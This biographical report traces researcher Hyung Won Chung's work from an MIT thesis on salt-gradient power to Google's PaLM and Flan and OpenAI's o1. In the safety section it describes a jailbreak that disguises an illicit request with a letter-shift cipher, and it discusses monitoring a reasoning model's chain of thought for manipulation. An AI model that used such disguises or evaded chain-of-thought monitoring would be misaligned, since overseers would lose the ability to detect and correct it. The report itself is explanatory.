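# The career of Hyung Won Chung, from MIT to Google Brain, OpenAI and Meta

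## A doctorate at MIT and the move into language models, to 2021

Hyung Won Chung (정형원) is a South Korean artificial intelligence researcher who helped build large language models at Google and then reasoning models at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a passage. A reasoning model is also trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

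In 2020 MIT awarded a doctorate in mechanical engineering to a student named Hyung Won Chung, almost certainly the subject of this report. By October of that year Chung was doing research at Google. On a personal website, Chung describes working at Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, on "whatever bottleneck stood in the way of further scaling", namely the training software T5X, the model PaLM and the Flan models. Chung moved to OpenAI in early 2023. Chung claims a "Foundational Contributor" credit there for o1-preview (September 2024), o1 (December 2024) and the research agent Deep Research (February 2025), and then led the training of a small coding model, Codex mini. In July 2025 the press reported a move to Meta, though the website still lists OpenAI as the employer.

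### Electricity from salt water

Chung's doctoral thesis is about pressure-retarded osmosis, a way of generating electricity from the difference in salt content between two streams of water, such as a river and the sea. A membrane between the streams lets water through and holds back most of the salt. Fresh water crosses to the salty side by osmosis unless the pressure there is high enough to stop it. The plant's operator pumps the salty side to a pressure below that point, so fresh water still comes through. More pressurised water therefore leaves the unit than went in, and the surplus drives a turbine. *On the present and future economic viability of stand-alone pressure-retarded osmosis* (Chung, Banchik and colleagues, 2017) analyses a design in which the rest of the outflow transfers its pressure to the incoming salt water, which reduces the pumping needed.

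The best pressure to apply is a compromise, because power is flow times pressure and raising the pressure reduces the flow. Ignoring losses, the flow through each square metre of membrane is A(ΔΠ − ΔP), where A is the membrane's permeability, ΔΠ the osmotic pressure difference and ΔP the applied pressure. Each square metre therefore yields a power of A(ΔΠ − ΔP)ΔP. This is zero when no pressure is applied or when the pressure stops the flow, and it is greatest when ΔP is half of ΔΠ, at A(ΔΠ)²/4. For seawater and river water, the maximum is 10.9 watts per square metre (W/m²).

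Researchers in the field mostly reported this figure, the power density of the membrane. Chung's thesis, *Technoeconomic analysis of pressure-retarded osmosis* (2020), written under the mechanical engineer John H. Lienhard V, instead looks for the bottlenecks in the whole system, because a power plant can be unviable even with a good membrane. Pumps consume part of the output, and membrane area costs money. The 2017 paper shows that the settings that extract the most energy require a large membrane, while quite different settings produce the cheapest electricity.

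Nobody had built a large plant that could provide real costs, so Chung and the co-authors used costs from reverse-osmosis desalination, a mature related technology. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made the electricity cheaper. Their estimates are therefore lower bounds, which can rule a design out but can't show that one would be profitable. For a 2-megawatt system, the lower bound was $1.20 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) with seawater and river water, $0.44 with desalination brine and wastewater, and $0.066 with river water and nearly saturated brine (26% salt by weight). Wind power then cost $0.074 per kWh, so only water with more than about 18% salt had a chance of competing.

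Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2018), in *Economic framework for net power density and levelized cost of electricity*, reduced the argument to one inequality, which the thesis takes up:

cost per kWh ≥ (K × CRF + M/L + W + H + R) / (P × t)

The numerator is the yearly cost per square metre of membrane. K is the cost of building the plant, and CRF is the fraction of that cost due each year, including interest. M is the price of the membrane, and L is its life in years. W, H and R are the yearly costs of labour, chemicals and replacement parts. In the denominator, P is the net power density after subtracting the power used by the plant's own pumps, and t is the number of operating hours in a year.

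With the paper's figures, the plant costs $239 per square metre to build, or about $22.40 a year when repaid over 25 years at 8% interest. A $15 membrane that lasts four years adds $3.75 a year, labour adds $5.44, and chemicals and parts bring the total to roughly $33. The plant runs 330 days a year, or 7,920 hours, so at 56.4 W/m² each square metre delivers about 447 kWh. Dividing $33 by 447 kWh gives $0.074 per kWh, which was by then also the average cost of American solar power. The thesis's main result is that the technology cannot match solar on cost below 56.4 W/m².

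The cost varies inversely with P, so it can easily be calculated for other values of P. The Norwegian company Statkraft, which ran a pilot plant until 2014, had put the threshold for profit at about 5 W/m², and researchers had repeated that number for years. At 5 W/m² the formula gives a cost of $0.83 per kWh. Even at 10.9 W/m², the maximum for seawater and river water without losses, the cost would be about $0.38 per kWh.

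One laboratory had reported 60 W/m², apparently above the threshold, from a membrane strip 7.7 centimetres long. Chung and colleagues reply that this was gross power and that the net figure was probably negative. As the membrane shrinks, gross power per square metre approaches a fixed limit, but pumping power per square metre grows without bound. They compare gross power density to a firm's revenue and net power density to its profit. Chung ends the thesis with designs that chain several membrane stages together, and identifies one that gains most of the benefit without much added complexity.

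### Is the engineer the same person?

Chung probably moved into language models from another field after a doctorate at MIT, but the evidence is indirect. Chung's website lists only "PhD at MIT", with no department, supervisor or thesis title, and its list of papers starts in 2020 with language models. Chung does not explain the change of field there.

Bibliographic indexes differ on whether the MIT engineer and the language-model researcher are the same person. The computer-science index CSAuthors, on its page *Hyung Won Chung*, lists a 2015 article in the journal *Entropy* alongside the language-model papers. Rankless, which uses a different database, lists 22 papers in its profile *Hyung Won Chung*, all on membranes and water purification, with Lienhard among the co-authors. According to Rankless, such databases vary in how they tell authors apart, so neither list proves much. The match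 in full name, university and date is better evidence. An engineer named Hyung Won Chung finished at MIT in 2020, and that October a Hyung Won Chung with an MIT doctorate published a first language paper from Google, as a member of a training programme open to people from other fields. It would be surprising if these were two different people. A CV or speaker biography that named the thesis would settle the matter.

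That programme was the Google AI Residency, which is credited in footnotes to Chung's first two Google papers. According to Meckley (2019), in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*, it lasted 12 months, and many of its members went on to permanent research jobs at Google. Lee and Eysenbach (2019), in *Writing Google AI residency letter*, recommended such residencies to people "switching from a job in another field" as an alternative to a doctorate in machine learning.

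The starting date is less certain. IQ.wiki, a weak source, gives 1 February 2020, but it also lists Chung's first role as research scientist, which is hard to reconcile with the footnotes. Google's call for its 2020 residents, as reposted by Opportunities for Africans, listed starting dates between June and October. A June start would have left only about four months before the first paper appeared, so Chung may well have arrived earlier. October 2020 is the latest possible date.

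### The terms the early papers use

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers little by little to improve the model's predictions. Software splits text into words and parts of words, called subwords, from a fixed vocabulary, and the model works with these rather than with letters. It looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one.

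Nearly all such models are Transformers, a design from 2017. A Transformer passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every piece of text draw on the others to varying degrees. In the encoder-decoder form, one part processes the input and another generates the output, while in the decoder-only form a single part does both. Chung's first papers used a third form, encoder-only, which processes text but does not generate it. Google's BERT is the standard example.

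In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns from general text to predict the next piece or, in BERT's case, pieces that the researchers have blanked out. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters.

### Vocabularies and embeddings

Chung's first two papers at Google are about models that handle about a hundred languages. The usual way to build a vocabulary for such a model is to pool all the text and keep the most frequent subwords, which favours languages with more text. "La" is a useful subword in French and Spanish, so the pooled method cuts the Swahili adverb *lazima* into "la" and "zima".

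In *Improving Multilingual Models with Language-Clustered Vocabularies* (2020), Chung, Garrette and colleagues built a separate vocabulary for each of 104 languages, then grouped the languages whose subwords overlapped. They built one vocabulary for each group and merged the results. On TyDi QA, a question-answering test in several languages, using eight groups scored 58.5, compared with 55.6 for a single group (the old method) and 55.5 for 104 groups, one for each language. The model was no larger and the training data were the same.

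In a test of finding names in text, the average score over 40 languages rose by 2.8 points, but the gains were uneven. Urdu rose from 32.9 to 61.8 while Russian fell from 65.5 to 62.0, so part of the effect came from moving vocabulary from well-served languages to neglected ones. A later model, *XLM-V* (2023), kept the clustering but changed how much vocabulary each group received, because the 2020 paper's rule had left several groups with too little.

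The second paper, *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models* (2020), appeared at a conference in 2021 with Chung and Thibault Févry as equal first authors. A language model needs one embedding table to read in subwords and another to turn its results into predictions, and standard practice was to use the same table for both. In the multilingual models of the time, this table held 47% to 71% of all parameters. But an encoder-only model generally needs the output table only during pretraining, and researchers discard it afterwards.

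Giving the model two tables barely helped unless they were different sizes. With the input table fixed at a small size, enlarging the output table from 128 to 3,072 numbers per subword raised the average score from 56.6 to 61.8, even though the models were the same size once the output table was removed. Chung and colleagues found that a larger output table kept the last layers from specialising too narrowly in the pretraining task.

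They then used the parameters saved on the input side to add more layers, and the average score reached 66.2, against 62.3 for an ordinary model of about the same size at fine-tuning. This size counts only the parameters kept for fine-tuning. Pretraining uses more, which they accept because a model is pretrained once and then used many times. Their full-scale model, RemBERT, beat the leading multilingual model, XLM-R, on every task they compared, after training on 1.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) against XLM-R's 6.3 trillion.

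### Do improvements to the Transformer transfer?

By 2021 researchers had published many modifications to the Transformer, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why. Chung's website lists sixteen authors for the paper, with Chung second.

The team rebuilt the modifications in one codebase and compared each with the same encoder-decoder model of 223 million parameters. They held the training settings fixed and kept either the parameter count or the amount of computation about equal. They pretrained each version, then fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. In a separate experiment, they trained each version to translate English into German. To see how much results varied by chance, they ran the early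 part of pretraining five times for each version.

Most modifications made no meaningful difference. Some that helped were small changes, such as a different activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) or separate embedding tables. The benefit of separate tables extended Chung's earlier result to a new kind of model. Other modifications improved results but needed more parameters or ran more slowly. Most of the remaining helpful ones had originated in the codebase the team was using, which suggests that a published improvement may depend on details of the software around it. Errors in the team's reimplementations could also explain the results, so the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all six confirmed it.

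The fixed settings are easier to object to, because a new design may need its own tuning, and the paper acknowledges that this constraint may be "overly idealistic". But the experiments measured whether a modification helps someone who adds it without retuning, which is how most people would use it.

The result has held up on newer designs. Zhao, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the test on later modifications in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), using decoder-only models of 1.2 and 3 billion parameters. Only two modifications beat the baseline at the smaller size after a strict statistical correction, and one of them broke down in training at the larger size. They also found that the usual measure, prediction error on held-out text, can mislead. One change to attention raised that error by just 2.4% but lowered accuracy on actual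 tasks by 16 percentage points.

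## Training large models at Google Brain, 2021 to early 2023

While publishing those early papers, Chung also helped write software for training much larger models. Google used it to train PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model announced in April 2022. Later that year, Chung was first author of the paper that introduced Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5, two families of models trained to follow instructions.

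### T5X and seqio

A model of PaLM's size does not fit on one chip. Its 540 billion parameters take up 1,080 gigabytes at two bytes each, and Google's TPU v4 chip, which it used for PaLM, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Training also needs memory for the intermediate results of every layer and for statistics on how each parameter has been changing. Engineers therefore split the model across many chips, which must exchange results constantly without spending most of their time waiting for each other.

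*Scaling Up Models and Data with t5x and seqio* (Roberts, Chung and colleagues, 2022) presents two open-source libraries for training large models. T5X runs the training and seqio supplies the data.

T5X combines two ways of dividing the work among chips. Data parallelism gives different chips different passages of text, while model parallelism has several chips process the same passage together, each holding a slice of the model's layers. Running D copies of the model, each spread across M chips, takes M × D chips.

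With M = 2 and D = 4, eight chips form four pairs. Each pair gets 16 passages from a batch of 64, and each chip in a pair holds half of the parameters. After each step the pairs combine the changes they have calculated, so the four copies of the parameters stay identical. Storing four copies wastes memory, so T5X can also divide the parameters across the pairs. Each chip then stores only an eighth of them and fetches others when it needs them, which increases traffic between chips.

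These schemes already existed under other names, but T5X made it easy to switch between them. A researcher labels the dimensions of the model's arrays, for example "batch" or "heads", and a separate setting assigns each label to one of the two kinds of parallelism or to neither. Researchers can change how the work is divided without rewriting the model, and a compiler works out most of the details.

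A Seqio task combines a data source with its preprocessing steps and evaluation metrics. The same task works for encoder-decoder and decoder-only models, and researchers can mix many tasks in chosen proportions. Seqio can also shuffle and number all the examples before training starts, so a crashed run can resume at the exact example where it stopped, without repeating earlier ones. Engineers can also skip a batch that makes training unstable, and compare two models on the same data in the same order.

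The paper has five lead authors, ordered by impact, and Chung is second. Adam Roberts, a co-author of the 2021 study of Transformer modifications, founded and led the project. Anselm Levskaya built the first prototype of T5X, James Bradbury wrote the code that divides models across chips, and Gaurav Mishra led seqio. According to the statement of contributions, Chung designed and wrote much of T5X and led its open-source release in October 2021. By the time of the paper, the two libraries had more than 1,000 users inside Google.

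### PaLM

PaLM is a decoder-only Transformer with a mostly standard design. In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) single out the T5X team among those whose work the model builds on. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two clusters, splitting the data between the clusters and using both data and model parallelism within each.

The chips training PaLM ran at 57.8% of their theoretical maximum speed, then a record for a language model of that scale. Part of this efficiency came from a change to the Transformer. Its layers normally run attention first and then a second block of calculations, but PaLM's layers run both at once.

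The training text contained 780 billion tokens, according to *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023). It consisted of web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, social media conversations and source code, and the model was trained on it in a single pass. About 22% was in languages other than English, and 5% was code.

PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 common English-language tests, with at most a few examples of each task in the prompt. It also beat the average human score on 58 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Performance on BIG-bench was still rising steadily with model size, which suggested that even larger models would do better.

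PaLM solved 58% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The previous best was 55%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that was trained on 7,500 such problems and used a calculator, along with a second model that checked its answers. Children aged 9 to 12 average about 60%.

Chung is the eighth of 67 authors on the PaLM paper. Google's announcement does not list each author's contribution, so the clearest evidence of Chung's role is the work on T5X.

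### Jason Wei and chain of thought

The maths result depended on a method developed by Jason Wei, a research scientist at Google Brain from 2020 to 2023. PaLM appears to be the first paper Chung and Wei wrote together, and they wrote at least six more by the end of 2022. Both later worked on o1 at OpenAI.

Researchers often test a language model with few-shot prompting, which places a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) added intermediate steps to the examples. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary example would give only the answer, 11, but the paper's version first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. With eight such examples in the prompt,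 PaLM's score on GSM8K more than doubled.

The benefit disappeared when the team had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, so it did not come just from the extra computation a model gets by writing more text before it answers. The benefit also disappeared when the reasoning came after the answer, so the examples did more than help the model recall relevant knowledge.

The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than they did without the steps. This was a reason to look for a way to train models to reason, and Wei had already worked on a suitable kind of training.

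### Teaching a model to follow instructions

A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, so it may repeat a user's question instead of answering it. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model further on many tasks phrased as requests, in the hope that it will also handle kinds of requests it has never seen. In 2021, Wei and others tried this with 62 tasks on a 137-billion-parameter model, under the name FLAN.

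*Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (October 2022) extended the idea to 1,836 tasks and to PaLM. Chung is first author and shares equal credit with Wei, Le Hou of Google and Shayne Longpre, then a student researcher there. Yi Tay, a co-author who worked for Google Brain in Singapore, names the same four as co-leads in *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2*.

The team took most of the tasks from existing collections. Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning*, a later paper with Chung and Wei among its authors, give the breakdown:

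- 1,554 tasks from a collection called Super-Natural Instructions
- 193 from another public collection, T0
- 80 from a mixture of the 2021 FLAN tasks with new dialogue and programming tasks
- 9 with written-out chains of thought

The first group supplied 85% of the tasks, but *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) puts its share of the training mixture at about 25%.

Templates turned each dataset into instructions. They varied the wording, the position of the instruction and the layout of the answer options. An invented arithmetic problem shows the main formats:

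| Format | Input | Output the model learns to produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction only | Answer this question. A library has 30 atlases on its shelves, lends out 12 and buys 4 more. How many are on the shelves now? | 22 |
| With examples | Two, three or five solved problems, followed by the same question | 22 |
| Chain of thought | Answer this question by reasoning step by step. A library has 30 atlases on its shelves, lends out 12 and buys 4 more. How many are on the shelves now? | After lending 12, the library has 30 − 12 = 18. Buying 4 more makes 18 + 4 = 22. The answer is 22. |
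| Inverted | Write an arithmetic problem whose answer is 22. | A library has 30 atlases on its shelves, lends out 12 and buys 4 more. How many are on the shelves now? |

Earlier projects had mostly trained on a single format, but Longpre and colleagues found that mixing few-shot examples with bare instructions improved the model's answers in both formats. Making as little as 5% of the training data few-shot examples was enough to improve its answers to bare instructions.

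All this took much less computation than pretraining. For the largest PaLM, it took 0.2% as much, according to *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022).

### What instruction fine-tuning changed

The team varied the model's size and the number of training tasks, and scores on unseen tasks rose with both. The table below gives results from Zhou and colleagues for two tests left out of the training tasks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to medicine, and BIG-Bench Hard has 23 difficult tasks from BIG-bench. The models answered without writing out their reasoning. T5 is an older encoder-decoder model from Google.

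| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | BIG-Bench Hard before | BIG-Bench Hard after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 25.3 | 50.3 | 27.4 | 40.2 |
| T5, 11 billion | 26.1 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 45.6 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 24.3 | 49.3 | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 55.1 | 59.6 | 37.4 | 47.5 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 71.3 | 73.5 | 49.1 | 57.9 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. With fine-tuning, the small models went from guessing to answering about half of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught them that much law and medicine, so they had probably learned it in pretraining but could not apply it to exam questions until they were fine-tuned. The largest PaLM could already do so, and its MMLU score rose by only 2.2 points.

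Singhal and colleagues reported that Flan-PaLM improved on PaLM by an average of 9.4% across the original paper's tests. That average includes two multilingual tests, on which the improvement was probably larger.

Flan-PaLM's best MMLU score was 75.2%, a record at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 86.4% for GPT-4, and later models have scored higher than both.

Yi Tay led a companion project to improve PaLM by a different method. Chung was third author of the resulting paper, *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The team briefly continued PaLM's pretraining on a mixture of tasks that included filling in missing stretches of text. A half-trained PaLM given this extra training matched the finished model, saving 4.4 million chip-hours. Adding Flan brought the MMLU score to 75.4% when the model wrote several chains of thought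 for each question and the most common answer was used.

Although there were only nine chain-of-thought tasks, they had a large effect. When Longpre and colleagues retrained the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 without them and asked it to reason through BIG-Bench Hard with a few examples in the prompt, its score fell from 35.2 to 12.0. Its score on a group of mostly mathematical reasoning tests fell from 34.1 to 24.6, but that is weaker evidence because the training collection included problems from some of the same datasets. Its direct answers also got worse, with its MMLU score falling from 52.4 to 46.9.

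A model this small cannot learn to reason from examples in a prompt, so it depends heavily on training. The effect on a 540-billion-parameter model could well be smaller. Chain-of-thought data was also not the most important ingredient for every test, since leaving out the inverted tasks lowered the MMLU score more, to 41.2.

### The release of Flan-T5

Google did not release PaLM or Flan-PaLM, but it released Flan-T5 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Flan-T5 came in five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and the smaller ones run on ordinary hardware. In early 2023 Longpre and colleagues also published the training data and templates, whereas much of the best-known work on instruction-following, including OpenAI's, relied on data that outsiders could not examine.

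The release gave people without Google's resources a strong model. With a few examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 52.4 on MMLU, against 47.1 for Meta's OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned model 58 times its size. The two projects used mostly the same tasks, so Longpre and colleagues suspect that Flan's varied templates and mixed formats explain much of the difference, though they can't be sure because the underlying models also differed. Flan-T5 was also a better starting point than plain T5 for training on one specific task, because it learned faster and usually ended up more accurate.

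Its main weakness came from the training tasks. As Tay points out, they were mostly academic datasets with short answers, while chatbot users often want long ones.

Singhal, Wei, Chung and colleagues found a similar gap in medicine. Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 17 points above the previous best. But clinicians judged that only 61.9% of its full answers to patients' questions agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers by other clinicians. Further tuning on a few medical examples raised the model's figure to 92.6%.

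### First work on reasoning

In October 2022, the month of the Flan paper, Chung also co-authored two papers that tested the limits of chain of thought. Wei was listed last on both, and Mirac Suzgun, a Stanford student, was among the lead authors.

One of these papers introduced BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), its creators kept 23 BIG-bench tasks, discarding those on which a published model had already beaten the average human rater and those that were too small or hard to score. Models had mostly answered the remaining tasks directly, so their low scores might have reflected how researchers asked the questions. Zhou and colleagues' figures support this, with the original PaLM scoring 49.1 when it answered directly and 63.7 when it reasoned first. By contrast, reasoning first lowered its MMLU score from 71.3 to 62.9, perhaps because many of those questions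 test recall.

BIG-Bench Hard has since become too easy for the strongest models. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a replacement, also points out that some of the old tasks had shortcuts. In one, the model must name the shape that a set of drawing commands produces, and the answer is a triangle whenever the commands contain exactly three straight lines.

The other paper, *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), tested whether chain-of-thought prompting works outside English. Professional translators put 250 GSM8K problems into ten languages. Across these languages and English, PaLM solved 18.6% of the problems when it answered directly, 48.1% when it reasoned in the language of the question and 51.3% when it reasoned in English.

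Swahili, one of the neglected languages in Chung's first Google paper, made up only 0.005% of PaLM's training text. Yet reasoning in English raised PaLM's score on Swahili math problems from 15.6% to 44.4%. When PaLM reasoned in the language of the question, its average score in the four rarest languages was within about three points of its average in six common ones. Evidently, most of what PaLM learned from English text carried over to other languages, and it had not learned arithmetic separately in each one.

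## Reasoning models, agents and lectures at OpenAI, 2023 to mid-2025

Chung and Wei moved together from Google to OpenAI in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025). They most likely moved in February. In January, Longpre and colleagues still listed both under Google Research, though a paper can give an author's old employer. BestHub's *Google AI Talent Defects to OpenAI Amid Bard Setbacks*, an undated and fairly weak source, says the two had announced their departure around the time of the troubled February debut of Google's chatbot Bard. By mid-March, OpenAI was crediting both for work on GPT-4.

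The GPT-4 report names Chung in three of its many contributor lists: 26 people who worked on model safety, nine who evaluated ChatGPT, and a larger group of staff who tested the model by trying to make it misbehave. Wei is in all three. Neither is listed as a core contributor, which is unsurprising since both had just joined OpenAI.

### How o1 learned to reason

Chain-of-thought prompting had used a few examples to get models to reason, and Flan had trained models to imitate reasoning that people wrote. For o1, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which doesn't depend on people writing out the steps. In outline, the model writes its own chains of thought, and the training software scores the attempts and adjusts the parameters to make reasoning like that in the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break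 hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one wasn't working, but it does not explain how OpenAI scored the attempts.

OpenAI published a chain of thought in which o1-preview, the early version released in September 2024, breaks a code. The prompt gives "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" as the coded form of "Think step by step", along with a second message to decode. The model finds by counting letters that each coded word is twice as long as the original. Taking every other letter doesn't work, so it tries treating each pair of letters as one. The first pair, o and y, must then produce T. Numbering the alphabet from 1 to 26 makes o 15 and y 25. Their sum, 40, and their difference, 10, don't fit, but their average is 20, which is T.

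The same rule works for every other pair in the example, so the model applies it to the second message. It miscounts the last word as 22 letters and has one letter left over. After several failed attempts to explain this, it numbers the letters one at a time, finds 20, and decodes the full message as "There are three R's in strawberry."

OpenAI found that o1 became more accurate with more computing power, whether it was used for reinforcement learning or for reasoning about each question. Before o1, scaling had mostly meant more pretraining. Now a company could also improve a finished model's answers by using more computing power for each one. In OpenAI's plots, accuracy rose with the logarithm of computing power in both cases, so each further gain requires multiplying the computing power, which soon becomes expensive.

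The test in those plots was AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. OpenAI's main comparison on the 2024 exams gives 12% for GPT-4o, its leading ordinary model at the time, and 74% for o1. The appendix has a slightly lower figure for GPT-4o and adds o1-preview:

| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
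| Most common answer of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |

Giving GPT-4o 64 attempts added only about four points, so extra attempts by an ordinary model can't account for o1's lead. When OpenAI had o1 generate 1,000 answers per problem and used a trained scoring function to choose among them, o1 scored 93%, enough to place among the top 500 students in the country. By late 2026, AI systems were proving famous open problems in mathematics.

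The improvement was more uneven in science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level questions, o1 scored 92.8% in physics against GPT-4o's 59.5%, but 69.2% in biology against 61.6%. Biology questions may depend more on knowing facts and less on working through steps. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

OpenAI lists 21 "Foundational Contributors" to o1 in alphabetical order, including Chung and Wei, which confirms the credit on Chung's website. It names seven research leaders separately and does not say what each of the 21 did. Chung also represented the model publicly. Sherwood News' *Two more top OpenAI researchers defect to Meta* shows Chung, Wei and their colleague Max Schwarzer with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman in a product announcement video from 5 December 2024, the month of the full o1 release.

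### Teaching a model its safety rules

OpenAI also used chains of thought to make models safer. Earlier, for GPT-4, it had used a copy of the model to classify each answer by a written rubric, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. The classification became part of the reward, and the model in training had to infer the rules from these rewards.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the rules themselves:

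1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It adds the relevant safety rules to a set of prompts and has a model answer them, which produces chains of thought that refer to the rules. A judge model with access to the rules filters out poor answers.
3. It removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. The model must now produce the relevant rules from memory.
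4. It continues with reinforcement learning, with the judge scoring the answers.

People write the rules but don't have to write sample answers. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how a pornographic website can take payments that the police can't trace. The user disguises the request by shifting every letter 13 places along the alphabet and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the message in its chain of thought, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

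The main result is that o1 resisted more "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's rules, while also refusing fewer harmless requests. Improving one of these usually makes the other worse. In OpenAI's September figures, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1-preview 0.84 on StrongREJECT, a test of jailbreak resistance scored from 0 to 1. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous, GPT-4o answered 92.4% and o1-preview 97.6%. Since o1-preview is also much better at reasoning, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of teaching it the rules.

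The method is in some tension with OpenAI's aim of monitoring o1's raw chain of thought for signs of, say, manipulation. That aim is one reason the company shows users only a summary, and competition is another. In September OpenAI argued that monitoring requires not training the chain of thought for "policy compliance", but fine-tuning on chains that cite the rules shapes what the model writes in its own.

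Chung is eleventh of the paper's 15 authors, just after Wei. Authorship is evidence that Chung contributed to the work, but it doesn't show Chung's own views on AI safety.

### SimpleQA, a test of what models know

A model asked for an obscure fact it never learned cannot work it out by reasoning and may invent an answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of this problem. Chung is third of the paper's eight authors. The test has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

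Human annotators wrote questions that were answerable by the end of 2023 and had a single answer that would not change over time. They checked four answers to each question from OpenAI's models, usually versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. A second annotator then answered it without seeing the first annotator's answer. The team dropped the question if the two disagreed or if their sources all came from one website. A third annotator answered 1,000 of the remaining questions. After examining the disagreements, the team estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

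A ChatGPT model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, called the F-score, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

F = 2C / (N + A)

where C is the number of correct answers, N the number of questions and A the number attempted. Declining to answer therefore costs less than answering wrongly.

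The paper points out a loophole: the score can still reward guessing. A guess adds 1 to A and, if it is right, 1 to C, so it raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half of F. With an F-score of 44.8%, a model gains from a guess that has only a 23% chance of being right. The paper's alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. The last column below applies a penalty of one point, which is an illustrative choice:

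| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | 63.4% | 9.4 | −55.3 |

GPT-4o beats Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on F-score but falls well behind when wrong answers are penalized, because it almost never declines to answer. The reasoning models' main advantage is also that they decline more often. o1-preview's share of correct answers is only 4.5 points higher than GPT-4o's, compared with a 35-point lead on AIME, and o1-mini's is slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini's.

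Wei and colleagues also tested how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, all the models gave figures that were too high. The team then asked each question 100 times and took the most frequent answer. For o1-preview, the frequency of that answer roughly matched its accuracy, so an answer given 70% of the time was right about 70% of the time.

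*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later reported wrong labels, duplicate questions and an uneven spread of topics in the original SimpleQA test. The corrected version has 1,000 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score, 55.6, when that version was released.

### Deep Research, BrowseComp and Codex mini

Deep Research, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is an agent that searches the web over many steps and writes a report on what it finds. It works much like a reasoning model, but instead of producing a single uninterrupted chain of thought, it reasons, runs a search, reads the results and reasons again about what to do next. According to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, these later reasoning models have full access to the tools in ChatGPT and can rotate or zoom in on an image as part of their reasoning.

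Chung claims the same "Foundational Contributor" credit for Deep Research as for o1. Sherwood News, citing *Wired*, also reports that Chung and Wei worked on it. Neither describes what Chung did.

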